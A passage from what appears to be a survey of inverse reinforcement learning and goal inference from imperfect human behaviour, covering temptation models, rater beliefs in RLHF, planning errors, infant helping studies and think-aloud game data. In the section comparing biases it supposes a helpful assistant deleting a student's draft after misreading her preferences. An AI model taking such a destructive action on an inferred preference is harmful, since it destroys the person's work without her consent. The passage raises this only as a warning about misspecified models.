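| | Value when Alice sets out | Value at the turning |
|---|---|---|
| Café | $10/(1+9) = 1.00$ | $10/(1+5) \approx 1.67$ |
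| Donut shop | $4/(1+5) \approx 0.67$ | $4/(1+1) = 2.00$ |

The café looks better from home, but the donut looks better at the turning. Dan, who values a donut at 10 and the café at 4, walks the same four minutes, takes the same turning and eats the same donut. An observer who sees only this walk can't tell whether the person gave in to temptation or wanted the donut all along.

A second donut shop opens four minutes from home in the other direction. Dan goes there, since the nearer donut is worth 2.00 to him and the old one 1.67. For Alice, the new shop is worth $4/5 = 0.80$, still less than the café, so she sets out for the café and gives in at the old donut shop as before. The observer can now tell them apart, provided that Dan knows about the new shop. If he doesn't, he will keep behaving like Alice. The observer could then watch a walk on which the way to the café passes no donut shop.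 Alice would reach the café, while Dan would head for the donut shop he knows.

Evans and colleagues also describe Beth, who has Alice's tastes but can predict her own weakness. Suppose a ten-minute route avoids the turning. At home, Beth values the café by that route at $10/11 \approx 0.91$. This is more than she values the donut she knows she would otherwise eat, so she takes the longer route. An observer who allows only for noise would think the detour was pointless.

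A program that modeled temptation inferred a 59% probability that a person preferred the café, based on three walks on which the person ate donuts twice and went to the café once. A version that left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

Evans and colleagues had no true reward to check this against, so they compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, which is within the reported 7-point margin of an even split. In another experiment, people who had already seen the diner go to the café twice and knew the diner had accurate information rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk. Without that background, both people and the program favoured false beliefs or a simple preference. The program did so because temptation explains the walk only within a narrow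 range of values. In the example above, with both donut shops open, Alice behaves as described only if a donut is worth between 3.3 and 5 to her.

Agreement with human judges is weaker evidence than agreement with a known reward, because the judges and the program could make the same mistake. The researchers listed finding a better standard as a priority.

Later theoretical work shows that hyperbolic discounting alone does not fully describe how a person plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that only exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same factor for every minute of delay, rules out preference reversals like Alice's. Under any other discount curve, people can handle these reversals differently, as Alice and Beth do when they take different routes despite sharing a curve. An observer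 who settles on the curve still has to decide whether the person plans like Alice or like Beth.

#### What raters believe about the system they rate

False beliefs also affect people who train AI systems by comparing clips of the systems' behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and one who doubts its steering will prefer the inland road, though both want the car to arrive quickly and safely.

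In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the raters believed it did. When the agent made no random moves, it earned an average of 7.92 points if its raters knew this, but 3.47 if they thought half its moves would be random. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who assumed none were. Accurate beliefs usually led to the highest score, but when 10% of moves were random, the agent earned more with raters who assumed none were.

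The team then tested whether real raters' choices depend on such beliefs. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then compared the same kinds of clips, choosing between faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more often. The effect was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.015$). The researchers had excluded 113 of 259 participants over data quality and used only answers given with extreme confidence. Participants who saw no introductory video did not differ significantly from either group. Still, the result suggests that when a rater chooses the slower clip, an observer may mistake doubt about the car for a preference for slow driving.

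#### What a driver fails to notice

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who plan well but leave things out. A driver in this model first selects a set $C$ of objects to pay attention to, then drives as though nothing else were on the road. The probability of selecting a set is

$$P(C) \propto \exp\Big(\text{value of the resulting drive} - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big).$$

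Here $|C|$ is the number of objects in the set, which represents mental effort, and $n_i(C)$ is the number of type $i$, such as patches of ice. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias for type $i$. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might have a negative weight for ice. The observer looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable, summing over every set of objects the driver might have considered.

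The first test used a small grid, where reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a parked car lost 100 and hitting a traffic cone lost 10. Ice carried no penalty but often made the car slide sideways. The observer received 125 drives from each of 1,000 simulated drivers. It recovered the weights for cones and ice well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers with quite different weights all pay attention to parked cars, and so drive alike.

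The researchers also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same behaviour as a preference. They generated 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a model that could explain them with a liking for ice, random errors and impatience. The best fit was poor. The fitted driver was noisier than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and visited only one of two icy patches that the original had crossed about equally often. Overlooking ice and liking it therefore produced different behaviour, but the researchers allowed only a few simple kinds of liking for ice, so the result does not contradict the proof that some reward fits any behaviour.

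A harder test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. It simulated 215 drivers with different biases about which vehicles to watch, and the observer reliably recovered the biases from 80 drives each, equivalent to 12 minutes at the wheel. The other vehicles followed recorded human paths, but a program drove the car under study. The observer was also given each driver's reward, so the study shows how to find a bias once the reward is known. It leaves inferring both together, and testing on human drivers, to later work.

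### Learning the planner from data

Listing biases in advance works only if the list contains the right one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether an observer could learn the planner from behaviour instead. Their neural network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training adjusts both the network and the guessed rewards until the policies match what the person did.

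Mindermann and Armstrong had proved that this can't work without further assumptions, so both versions of the method assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version also assumed that the observer knows what the person wanted in some tasks, and learned the planner from those. The other also assumed that the person is close to optimal, and began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner.

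The team simulated 12 people on grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. The team gave each observer 8,000 policies and scored it by the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the reward it inferred.

| What the observer assumes | Perfect planner | Noisy but unbiased planner | Average of all 12 |
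|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning, using a network | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann planning, using a network | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, 7,000 rewards known | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, close to optimal | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Unknown planner, no further assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Near-perfect planning, calculated exactly | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% |

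The top two rows show the same asymmetry that Ghosal and colleagues later found. Treating a noisy person as perfect gave very bad results, much worse than treating a perfect person as noisy.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was small compared with the accuracy lost by using a network instead of exact calculation. This fits the people without noise, for whom the exact method earned between 87% and 99%, but not most of the noisy ones. On average, both learned planners beat the exact method. However, the version with known rewards was given what the person wanted in seven-eighths of cases, and few observers will ever have that much information.

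Without either extra assumption, the observer scored 2.6% for all 12 simulated people, whatever their bias. The identical scores suggest that the network had learned to produce the behaviour without using the reward, much like the indifferent planner in the proof. Yet it predicted moves better than any other method. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal and 26% for the exact method, which had recovered the reward almost completely. The 26% is low partly because several moves are equally good on some squares. Even so, an engineer who chose an observer by its predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred rewards least accurately.

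### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues found that an observer can learn more about a person's goals when that person is irrational than when they are perfectly rational. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, varied the strength of each, and told the observer exactly which irrationality it was watching. In small random environments, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person.

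A biased person's actions can reveal more about their goals than a rational person's, because a rational person may do the same thing whatever they want. In one of the paper's examples, a driver has to merge into traffic and may care a little or a lot about speed. A driver who looks far enough ahead merges between the same two cars in either case. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake. An observer who sees this and knows the driver is short-sighted learns that speed matters to the driver.

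The researchers tested four possible preferences. A driver who looked seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all of them, and the observer gained 0.004 units of information, practically nothing. With a horizon of five steps the gain was 0.562, and with three steps it was 0.696. These figures are what one would expect if one of the four preferences led to overtaking at five steps and two did at three steps. Dividing four equally likely preferences into one and three yields

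$$-\tfrac14\ln\tfrac14 - \tfrac34\ln\tfrac34 \approx 0.562,$$

and dividing them into two and two yields $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

For the same reason, an observer of film choices could rank every genre only if the viewer sometimes picked the worse ones. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might be reasonable in a simulator, but less so on a real road, where short-sighted driving could be dangerous.

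An observer can use this extra information only if it knows about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, with $\beta$ fixed at 10, its conclusions were often worse than its starting beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a larger one further off. The observer concluded that the larger reward was worth little more than the nearby one. Some of the damage may have come from the high $\beta$, since Ghosal and colleagues found that lower values do less harm.

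In many cases, an observer with a rough idea of the bias did better than one that assumed only noise. This held when the observer assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength, and when it recognised short-sightedness but used the wrong formula for it.

Confusing biases that are less alike can be much worse. Shah and colleagues describe a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights, having underestimated the work. An observer that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night. A helpful assistant could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

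### How wrong the model can be

Each of these experiments covers a few biases. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a general relationship between errors in the model of the person and errors in the inferred reward.

Their first, discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of recordings, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only at the recorded angles. A real person is unlikely to be biased at one angle and unbiased at another a tenth of a degree away.

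The second result excludes such cases by requiring behaviour to respond smoothly to what the person wants. If $\theta^*$ is the list of numbers that describes the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ is the observer's estimate, then

$$\text{average of } \|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and $c$ measures how strongly the choices depend on the reward. Halving $D$ halves the bound, so improving the model of the person is worth the effort even if it never becomes perfect.

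The smoothness condition means, roughly, that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues consider this natural, since making chocolate better never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. They also give an exception, and Beth is another. With only the original donut shop open, she takes the direct road if a donut is worth less than 3.3 to her, because she knows she will resist it. Between 3.3 and about 5.5, she takes the detour. Above 5.5, she takes the direct road again, because she wants the donuts. An observer who sees her take the direct road can't tell whether she cares about donuts very little or very much. The guarantee may therefore fail for people who plan around their own weaknesses.

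Hong and colleagues tested their bound in grid environments and a spacecraft-landing game. They used several biases they designed and one derived from recordings of human players. In each case, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. The human recordings make this more persuasive than a purely simulated test, though one game is a narrow sample of human behavior.

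Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They worked out exactly which departures from an assumed model keep the error in the inferred reward below a chosen limit, and concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors. The two papers agree about the worst case but differ on how far an observer can rely on avoiding it. Simulations can't settle that, because the answer depends on which departures real people make.

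Most of this work assumes that a person's policy stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes this point about earlier models of flawed planners, including that of Evans and colleagues. The simulated Alice will give in at the same turning on every walk, but a real person might start taking Beth's route after a week. An observer that assumed a fixed policy could then mistake the change for a new preference for long walks.

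## Models of slips and mistaken plans compared with human observers

Most of the simulated people in those tests had a single flaw that affected everything they did. Real people make different kinds of mistakes at different times, such as forgetting a bus pass one morning and taking a wrong turning the next, and an observer has to work out which kind has occurred. Alanqary and colleagues built a model to do this. Their simulated agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, settle on a plan without looking far enough ahead, or do something it had not planned. They showed people animations of an agent making such mistakes and compared the goals people inferred with those the model inferred.

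### One simulated run

The agent's plans go wrong because planning takes effort. It looks ahead a limited distance, carries out whatever plan it has found, and then plans again.

Suppose the agent wants a red gem six squares away, along a corridor with two locked doors. It carries one key, which works only once. In the other direction, a third locked door leads to a room with two more keys. The agent can get the gem only by using its key on the third door first. This maze is invented, but the run below uses the values that Alanqary and colleagues fitted to their own mazes.

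1. The agent's goal is drawn from the three gems in the maze, each with probability 1/3. It is red.
2. The agent draws a search budget, which is the number of situations it will examine before it stops looking. Before each one there is a 10% chance of a strike against continuing, and the second strike ends the search. (This is a negative binomial distribution with $r = 2$ and $q = 0.9$.) The average budget is 18, but about 15% of budgets are 5 or less. This one is 5.
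3. The agent searches. It scores each situation by adding the steps needed to get there to the estimated steps from there to the gem, and the estimate ignores doors. One square along the corridor scores $1 + 5 = 6$, and one square towards the spare keys scores $1 + 7 = 8$. The agent examines a situation with probability proportional to $\exp(-\text{score}/\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the odds in favour of the corridor are $e^{(8-6)/0.5} = e^4$, or about 55 to 1. The search goes down the corridor and through the first door, and the budget runs out before it gets to the second.
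4. The agent carries out this partial plan. At each step there is a 5% chance ($\varepsilon_a = 0.05$) that it does something else, chosen at random from the available actions. A plan of five actions has a 77% chance of going through without a slip. After a slip that takes it somewhere unexpected, the agent makes a new plan.
5. The plan runs out behind the first door. The agent draws a new budget, but no budget is large enough, because the key is gone.

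The agent in this run did what it planned to do, so the failure is purely a mistaken plan. The mistake comes from a bias, because the agent always ignores doors when it estimates distance.

### Extending plans only as actions arrive

To infer a goal exactly from such an agent's actions, an observer would have to consider every plan the agent might have made, with every budget and every order of search, which would take far too long. Alanqary and colleagues instead used an approximation called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The algorithm keeps a few hundred guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan that an agent with that goal might have formed.

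Each time the agent moves, the algorithm checks whether the plan in each guess already covers that step. If a plan has run out, the algorithm draws a new budget and extends the plan a little, just as the agent would. It then gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. When a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, it copies those and drops most of the others. It can also revise the copies by trying a goal near the agent's current position, or a new plan that starts around where the agent left the old one. These revisions can bring back a goal the algorithm had discarded.

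The usual Boltzmann approach must compute the best action in every situation, for every goal, before the agent moves. In mazes with around 100,000 possible situations, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran it for 250,000 updates without getting a usable result. Sequential Inverse Plan Search examined about 2,100 situations per trajectory.

### The agent that locks its gem away

The first experiment used 16 animated trajectories in mazes like the one above. In some, the agent took the best route. In others, it made a few wrong moves and corrected them, or had to go back for a key it had missed. In the rest, it wasted its keys and could never reach its gem. Alanqary and colleagues recruited 20 viewers online and analysed the answers of 18, excluding two who failed comprehension checks or guessed. The animations paused at chosen points, and the viewers marked whichever gem or gems seemed most likely to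 be the goal. They earned more for putting more probability on the right gem.

In one animation, the agent wants a red gem behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting two other keys, then gets stuck at the second. The viewers recognised that red was the goal as soon as the first door opened, at step 8, although they knew the agent could not reach the gem. The three-level model also gave red a high probability at that step. The Boltzmann model instead moved probability from red to yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

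The Boltzmann model switches because it assumes that worse errors are rarer and that the agent knows where every action leads. Opening that door removes any chance of getting red, so it is one of the least likely actions for an agent that wants red, and seeing the agent do it counts as evidence against red. In the three-level model, a short search would lead an agent that wants red to open the door. An assistant that relied on the Boltzmann model would give up on the person's goal when the person most needed help with it.

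Over all 16 trajectories, the three-level model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with the viewers' average judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and this was higher than for any of the alternatives. The researchers chose the model's parameters to maximise this correlation, which somewhat inflates the figure. But they tried only 24 combinations, and the model still did better than the alternatives with all but a few of them.

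The fitted Boltzmann model shows how badly that formula suits these mazes. Every action costs 1 point, so a step away from a gem is worth 2 points less than a step towards it. The best-fitting value of the parameter that plays the role of $\beta$ was 0.125, the lowest that the researchers tried. The odds of stepping towards the gem rather than away from it are then

$$e^{0.125 \times 2} \approx 1.28 \text{ to } 1,$$

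which describes someone wandering almost at random. It also makes backtracking nearly meaningless. If an agent takes two steps back towards a key, this model favours the gem that needs the key by only about 1.6 to 1. If unplanned steps have a 5% chance, and an agent that wanted another gem would never plan to go back, the same two steps favour it by at least 361 to 1.

An earlier pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found the same difference. Viewers watched an agent head for a yellow gem and then turn back for a second key, which it needed for the blue one. They switched their guesses to blue when the agent turned back, and so did Sequential Inverse Plan Search. A Boltzmann observer kept favouring yellow, because it treats undoing earlier steps as fairly ordinary noise. The pilot is weak evidence by itself, since it covered ten trajectories and had only eight viewers according to the main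 text, or five according to the supplement.

### "Paer" for "pear"

In the second experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five English words, and viewers knew the five possible words in advance. The researchers analysed data from 27 of the 32 people they recruited. Each person watched 10 of 16 animations, which paused after every block moved.

Words are complicated enough for people to get wrong in their heads, so this version of the model includes confusion about the goal. At each step there is a 20% chance ($\varepsilon_g = 0.2$) that the agent's goal switches from the right word to a random rearrangement of its letters, or back again if it has already switched. Taken literally, this means that in a long run the agent has the wrong spelling in mind nearly half the time, but the confusion matters only when the agent makes a new plan. The 20% is a value that makes the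 model agree with viewers, not an estimate of how often people misspell words.

In one animation, the agent means to spell "pear" but builds "paer". Viewers settled on "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower, and stayed confident when the agent later corrected the order. The three-level model's inferences followed the same pattern. The Boltzmann model rated words like "reap" as more likely because they take fewer moves to reach. Restacking "paer" upside down spells "reap" in four moves, while "pear" takes six. Its inferences depended on the moves remaining and not on how the tower had been built. Overall, the three-level model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with the viewers' judgments.

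"Paer" looks like a mistake partly because it was not on the list of five words. Suppose an observer allows that a builder might really want a tower that reads "paer". Four letters have 24 arrangements, so if the builder confuses the goal once, with probability 0.2, the probability that a builder wants "pear" and sets out to build "paer" is

$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{24} = \tfrac{1}{600}.$$

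An observer who thinks that more than one builder in 600 wants "paer" should conclude that this one does, until the builder starts to correct the tower. The short list supplies the normative assumption that builders want English words. That assumption is safe in this game, but observers in daily life have no such list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) goes further by describing goals as open-ended computer programs, while still allowing for limited planning. An observer that can consider any goal depends even more on its prior to recognise a misspelling.

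### Removing one kind of mistake at a time

To test which parts of the model mattered, Alanqary and colleagues removed each kind of mistake from it in turn and refitted the rest. In the mazes, the version without limited planning matched viewers much less well when the agent had a mistaken plan, and the version without slips did much worse when the agent took false steps. When the only errors were false steps, the simpler models did slightly better than the full one. This is understandable, because the full model allows for a mistaken plan behind every false step, even though those animations contained no mistaken plans.

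The results were more mixed for the block towers, where the full model did best on misspellings but other versions did slightly better on mistaken plans and on slips. Even the Boltzmann model matched viewers well on mistaken plans. The researchers suspect that these mistakes were so brief that they could pass for noise, since the agent only had to undo one or two actions. The version without slips did worst on every kind of trajectory.

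An observer that leaves out some kinds of error may report a high rate of another kind in someone who seldom makes it. In the full model of block stacking, the agent slips on 5% of actions. The best-fitting rate was 20% when goal confusion was removed from the model, and the same when limited planning was removed instead. Without these features, the models could account for misspellings and short-sighted plans only as slips.

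Whether the viewers themselves told the kinds of mistake apart is less clear. After each of the last two animations, the researchers asked whether the agent had made a mistake, and what it was. Everyone answered correctly when there was no mistake. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the mazes and 70% with the blocks, but viewers identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. The paper concludes that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake, and that they intuitively distinguish between kinds of mistake. The first conclusion fits these answers well. The second is based on the correlations, which concern goals, and a viewer could correctly infer that the agent wanted the red gem without knowing whether it had planned badly or taken a wrong step.

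The researchers also designed the mistakes themselves, so that each trajectory would suggest one kind more than the others. They shared the intuitions about error that the model formalises, and ambiguous cases might produce less agreement.

### Infants who see past a failure

By 18 months, children can infer what someone is trying to do from failed attempts. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995), an adult showed 18-month-olds five unfamiliar toys. With one group, the adult tried to do something with each toy and failed three times. For example, his hand kept slipping off the end of a dumbbell as he tried to pull it apart. These children never saw the intended acts completed, but when they were given the toys, they performed those acts in 40 of 50 trials. Children who had watched the adult succeed did so in 38 of 50. In two comparison groups, where the adult either did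 nothing with the toys or handled them in some other way, the figures were 12 and 10 of 50.

Meltzoff tested whether the toys might have suggested the acts once the children's attention was on the right part, using a mechanical device whose pincers slid off the dumbbell as the adult's fingers had. After watching the machine, 10% of children pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% after watching a person. Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants' behavioral reenactment of "failed attempts"*, tested the same possibility by adding conditions that drew attention to what the objects could do and to how close together their parts were. When they counted only each infant's first action, infants who had seen the complete act produced it more often than those who had seen a failed attempt. This suggests that a failed attempt conveys less than a success, a difference Meltzoff's totals did not show.

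Helping is a stronger test, because the infant has to judge whether the adult minds the outcome. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months on ten tasks, each with one version in which an adult had a problem and one in which he did not. In one task, the adult either accidentally dropped a marker and reached for it without success, or deliberately threw it on the floor. The marker ended up on the floor either way, so infants could tell whether it was an accident only from the adult's behaviour. They handed it back significantly more often when he had dropped it. Infants helped more in the problem version of six of the ten tasks, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once, usually within seconds and before the adult had looked at them or said anything.

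One of the six tasks involved a mistaken plan. A spoon fell through a hole into a box, and the adult tried to reach it through the hole, unaware of a flap in the side. Infants opened the flap for him. Three young chimpanzees who took similar tests helped reliably only when a person was reaching for something. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to understand.

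Infants even younger than this respond to the reason for a failure. In *Unwilling versus unable*, by Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, a woman failed to hand over a toy, either because she was teasing or because she accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was teasing, but 6-month-olds showed no difference. The helping results also extend beyond one culture. According to the review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help adults who have a problem and do little or nothing when there isn't one, although overall rates of helping vary.

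These studies show that infants are sensitive to effort, repeated attempts and reaching, all of which the adults acted out clearly. They don't show that infants have a theory of error. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, infants recognised what a character was trying to get, but did not distinguish between a second character who made it easier to get and one who made similar movements that helped little or not at all.

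### Errors that depend on the body

The three-level model gives every action the same 5% chance of a slip, but jumping onto a narrow ledge goes wrong more often than walking across a room. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, GenEA, that accounts for this difference. It simulates an agent's body, the objects around it and gravity, and adds random error to the point where each movement ends. The error is smallest when a hand places a block, larger when the agent walks, and largest when it jumps. By the paper's figures, a jump aimed at the centre of a platform 1.2 units wide, the narrowest used, would miss about 22% of the time, while a walking error that large would be extremely rare.

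The researchers ran three experiments with 60 people each. In the first, people saw one or two hands picking up blocks and judged which of two finished arrangements the person was building, or saw the finished arrangement and judged which action came first. In the second, they judged whether someone had used one hand or two, and in the third, how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. GenEA's results correlated with their judgements at 0.88, 0.93 and 0.91. People judged light wooden platforms harder to cross than heavy stone ones of the same shape. GenEA's results showed the same difference, but those of a version without physics did not.

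This could help an observer separate execution noise from preference. Someone who lands in the puddle after a difficult jump probably didn't mean to, but someone who walks into it along a dry path may like puddles. GenEA has not yet been tested on this distinction, because the goal trials showed a single action with two possible outcomes, and none of them showed a failure. It also has no equivalent of the short search that locks the gem away. It searches through the possible plans and uses the Boltzmann formula to make those requiring less energy more likely. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) builds directly on the work of Zhi-Xuan and others, but its agents also choose actions by the Boltzmann formula, using the estimated cost of the best plan from where they believe they are. These agents can have false beliefs, but the model does not include mistakes caused by ending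 a search too early.

### Matching people and finding the goal

A model can agree with human viewers and still be wrong about the agent's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy separately, on simulated trajectories whose goals they knew. One of their comparison methods scores each goal by how much longer the agent's route is than the shortest route to that goal. Another is a Boltzmann observer, which had an unfair advantage because it was given in advance the situations the agents would visit. The table gives the average probability each method assigned to the true goal after three-quarters of a suboptimal trajectory.

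| Task | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Boltzmann, with advance knowledge | Extra route length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger, 3 goals | 62% | 81% | 53% |
| Keys, doors and gems, 3 goals | 54% | 43% | 64% |
| Block words, 5 goals | 96% | 45% | 91% |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 80% | 52% | 100% |

No method was best in every comparison. In the mazes, the route-length method gave the true gem more probability than Sequential Inverse Plan Search did, but in the backtracking example its guesses changed in a much less human-like way. It gave the yellow gem too much probability and was slow to shift away from it. It also needed up to 30 times as much computation. However, Sequential Inverse Plan Search had an advantage because the researchers generated these trajectories with the same planning model that it assumes.

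The table also provides little evidence about failed plans, because most of these tasks do not allow irreversible failure. The paper gives no separate accuracy figure for trajectories that end in one, but it describes two examples in detail. In the first, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its only key on the first of the doors in its way. Sequential Inverse Plan Search identified blue as the agent turned towards that door, and still favoured blue after the key was gone. The Boltzmann observer favoured red throughout. The route-length method, which assumes that every goal is still reachable, eventually gave all three gems equal probability, including one it had already ruled out. In the second example, the route-length method switched to the only gem the agent could still get, while Sequential Inverse Plan Search was again correct.

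Those successes relied on the step that revises old guesses. The researchers say that highly suboptimal and failed plans generally require this step, but that it is hard to tune. They left it out when they measured accuracy, so the measured accuracy doesn't apply to the version that handled the failures.

The algorithm's accuracy also depends on how haphazardly the agent plans. When simulated block-stackers judged their progress only by counting the unmet parts of the goal, the algorithm ranked the right word first 43% of the time, compared with 87% for agents whose planning matched its assumptions. Giving the algorithm the counting rule did not help, as accuracy was then 37%. These agents behaved so randomly that their actions revealed little about the goal.

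Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had five people play both games with assigned goals, producing 75 trajectories for each game. Three-quarters of the way through each trajectory, the algorithm ranked the true goal first in 79% of the mazes and 73% of the block towers, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. The algorithm was given the short list of possible goals but no information about how these people planned.

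## Recordings of people whose intentions are known

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues told each of five real people which gem or word to aim for, so they could score their algorithm against a known goal. Most recordings of human behaviour don't include the person's goal. In a few larger collections it is known because people said what they were trying to do, followed written instructions or played a game whose rules define winning. Researchers can use these collections to estimate roughly how often real people make each kind of error, which they can't do with simulations.

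### Players who think aloud

Liu and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives players a grid of coloured shapes and no instructions. The researchers asked each paid participant to play three games, and a reminder to keep talking appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The dataset covers 64 people and 144 completed games, with 136,876 actions matched to what the player was saying at the time.

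Researchers can use the speech to separate three kinds of error. A wrong belief is a rule that conflicts with the game's code and that the player has accepted, not one they are still testing. For example, one player was convinced that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, and later found that clicking its white end was enough. A failed attempt doesn't achieve a goal or subgoal the player had in mind. Another player put an orange piece in place, then moved a yellow one and discovered that the orange piece moved with it. An execution error is an input other than the one the player intended, such as a click just outside a button.

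| | Recorded | Later corrected | Share corrected | Average per completed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs | 15 | 11 | 73% | 0.1 |
| Failed attempts | 1,002 | 916 | 91% | 7.0 |
| Execution errors | 136 | 134 | 99% | 0.9 |

Most failed attempts result from mistaken plans, though a sensible plan can also fail in an unfamiliar game. The category of execution errors includes both slips and execution noise, since a click can miss because the player was distracted or because their hand was inaccurate.

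A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the labelling in the dataset, and Liu and colleagues checked samples by hand. They agreed with all 30 of the labels they checked that marked when a rule first took effect, 97 of 100 that marked when a player understood it, and all 30 that described what an action was for. A sample of 30 could still contain no mistakes if the error rate were nearly 10%. They report no such check for the error labels, on which the table depends.

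The count of wrong beliefs is probably much too low, because people rarely state a false belief they take for granted. They are more likely to mention confusion, and players said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule. The researchers also labelled 119 successful games played by AI agents, which write out much of their reasoning, and found 593 wrong beliefs. The researchers think the difference arises partly because the agents state their conclusions explicitly.

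### Watching the same games without sound

An observer who sees only the actions can know the rules of the game and every input, but has to guess what the player believed or intended. In the rocket example, a prompt correction was a sign of a slip. But players in these games eventually correct nearly everything, so an observer can infer little from a correction alone.

Suppose an observer knows that something went wrong and that it was either a failed attempt or an execution error. Before seeing what the player does next, the observer should put the probability of an execution error at

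$$\frac{136}{136 + 1{,}002} \approx 12.0\%.$$

The probability rises only to $134/1{,}050$, or 12.8%, if the player corrects the error, and falls to $2/88$, or 2.3%, if the player never does. A missing correction is therefore much better evidence than a correction, but it is rare, and the 2.3% figure is based on two cases.

The observer has to look at how and when the player recovers. The player who missed the button clicked again slightly to one side, while the player with the linked pieces worked out a new order of moves. Suppose players immediately repeat almost the same action after 90% of execution errors and 5% of failed attempts (both figures are invented). An immediate near-repeat would then raise the probability of an execution error from 12% to 71%. Liu and colleagues don't report how quickly players recovered from each kind of error, but someone could measure it from the recordings.

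The 71% figure is well short of certainty because failed attempts are over seven times as common as execution errors. The recorded execution errors amount to only about one per 1,000 actions, whereas the agent slipped on one action in 20 in the model that Alanqary and colleagues fitted to viewers' judgements. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the annotators could confirm an execution error only when they could tell what the player had meant to do. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an observer who assumed a 5% slip rate in these games would dismiss many deliberate actions as slips.

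### Actions taken to learn

Many of those deliberate actions were experiments. According to Liu and colleagues, 47.2% of actions served only to pursue a goal, 9.1% only to gather information, and 28.4% to do both. They don't give a purpose for the remaining 15%. Purely exploratory actions outnumbered execution errors by about 90 to 1, so an observer who didn't consider exploration would misread a large part of every game.

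Among the actions meant to gather information, including those that also pursued a goal, 49.2% tested a specific idea about the rules, 40.6% explored something unfamiliar without a particular idea in mind, and 9.8% followed up a surprise. One player suspected that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, drew it and was right. Later the character landed somewhere unexpected, so the player tried other patterns and eventually proposed that the character's size affected where it went. Without the commentary, these later actions could easily look like a series of mistakes.

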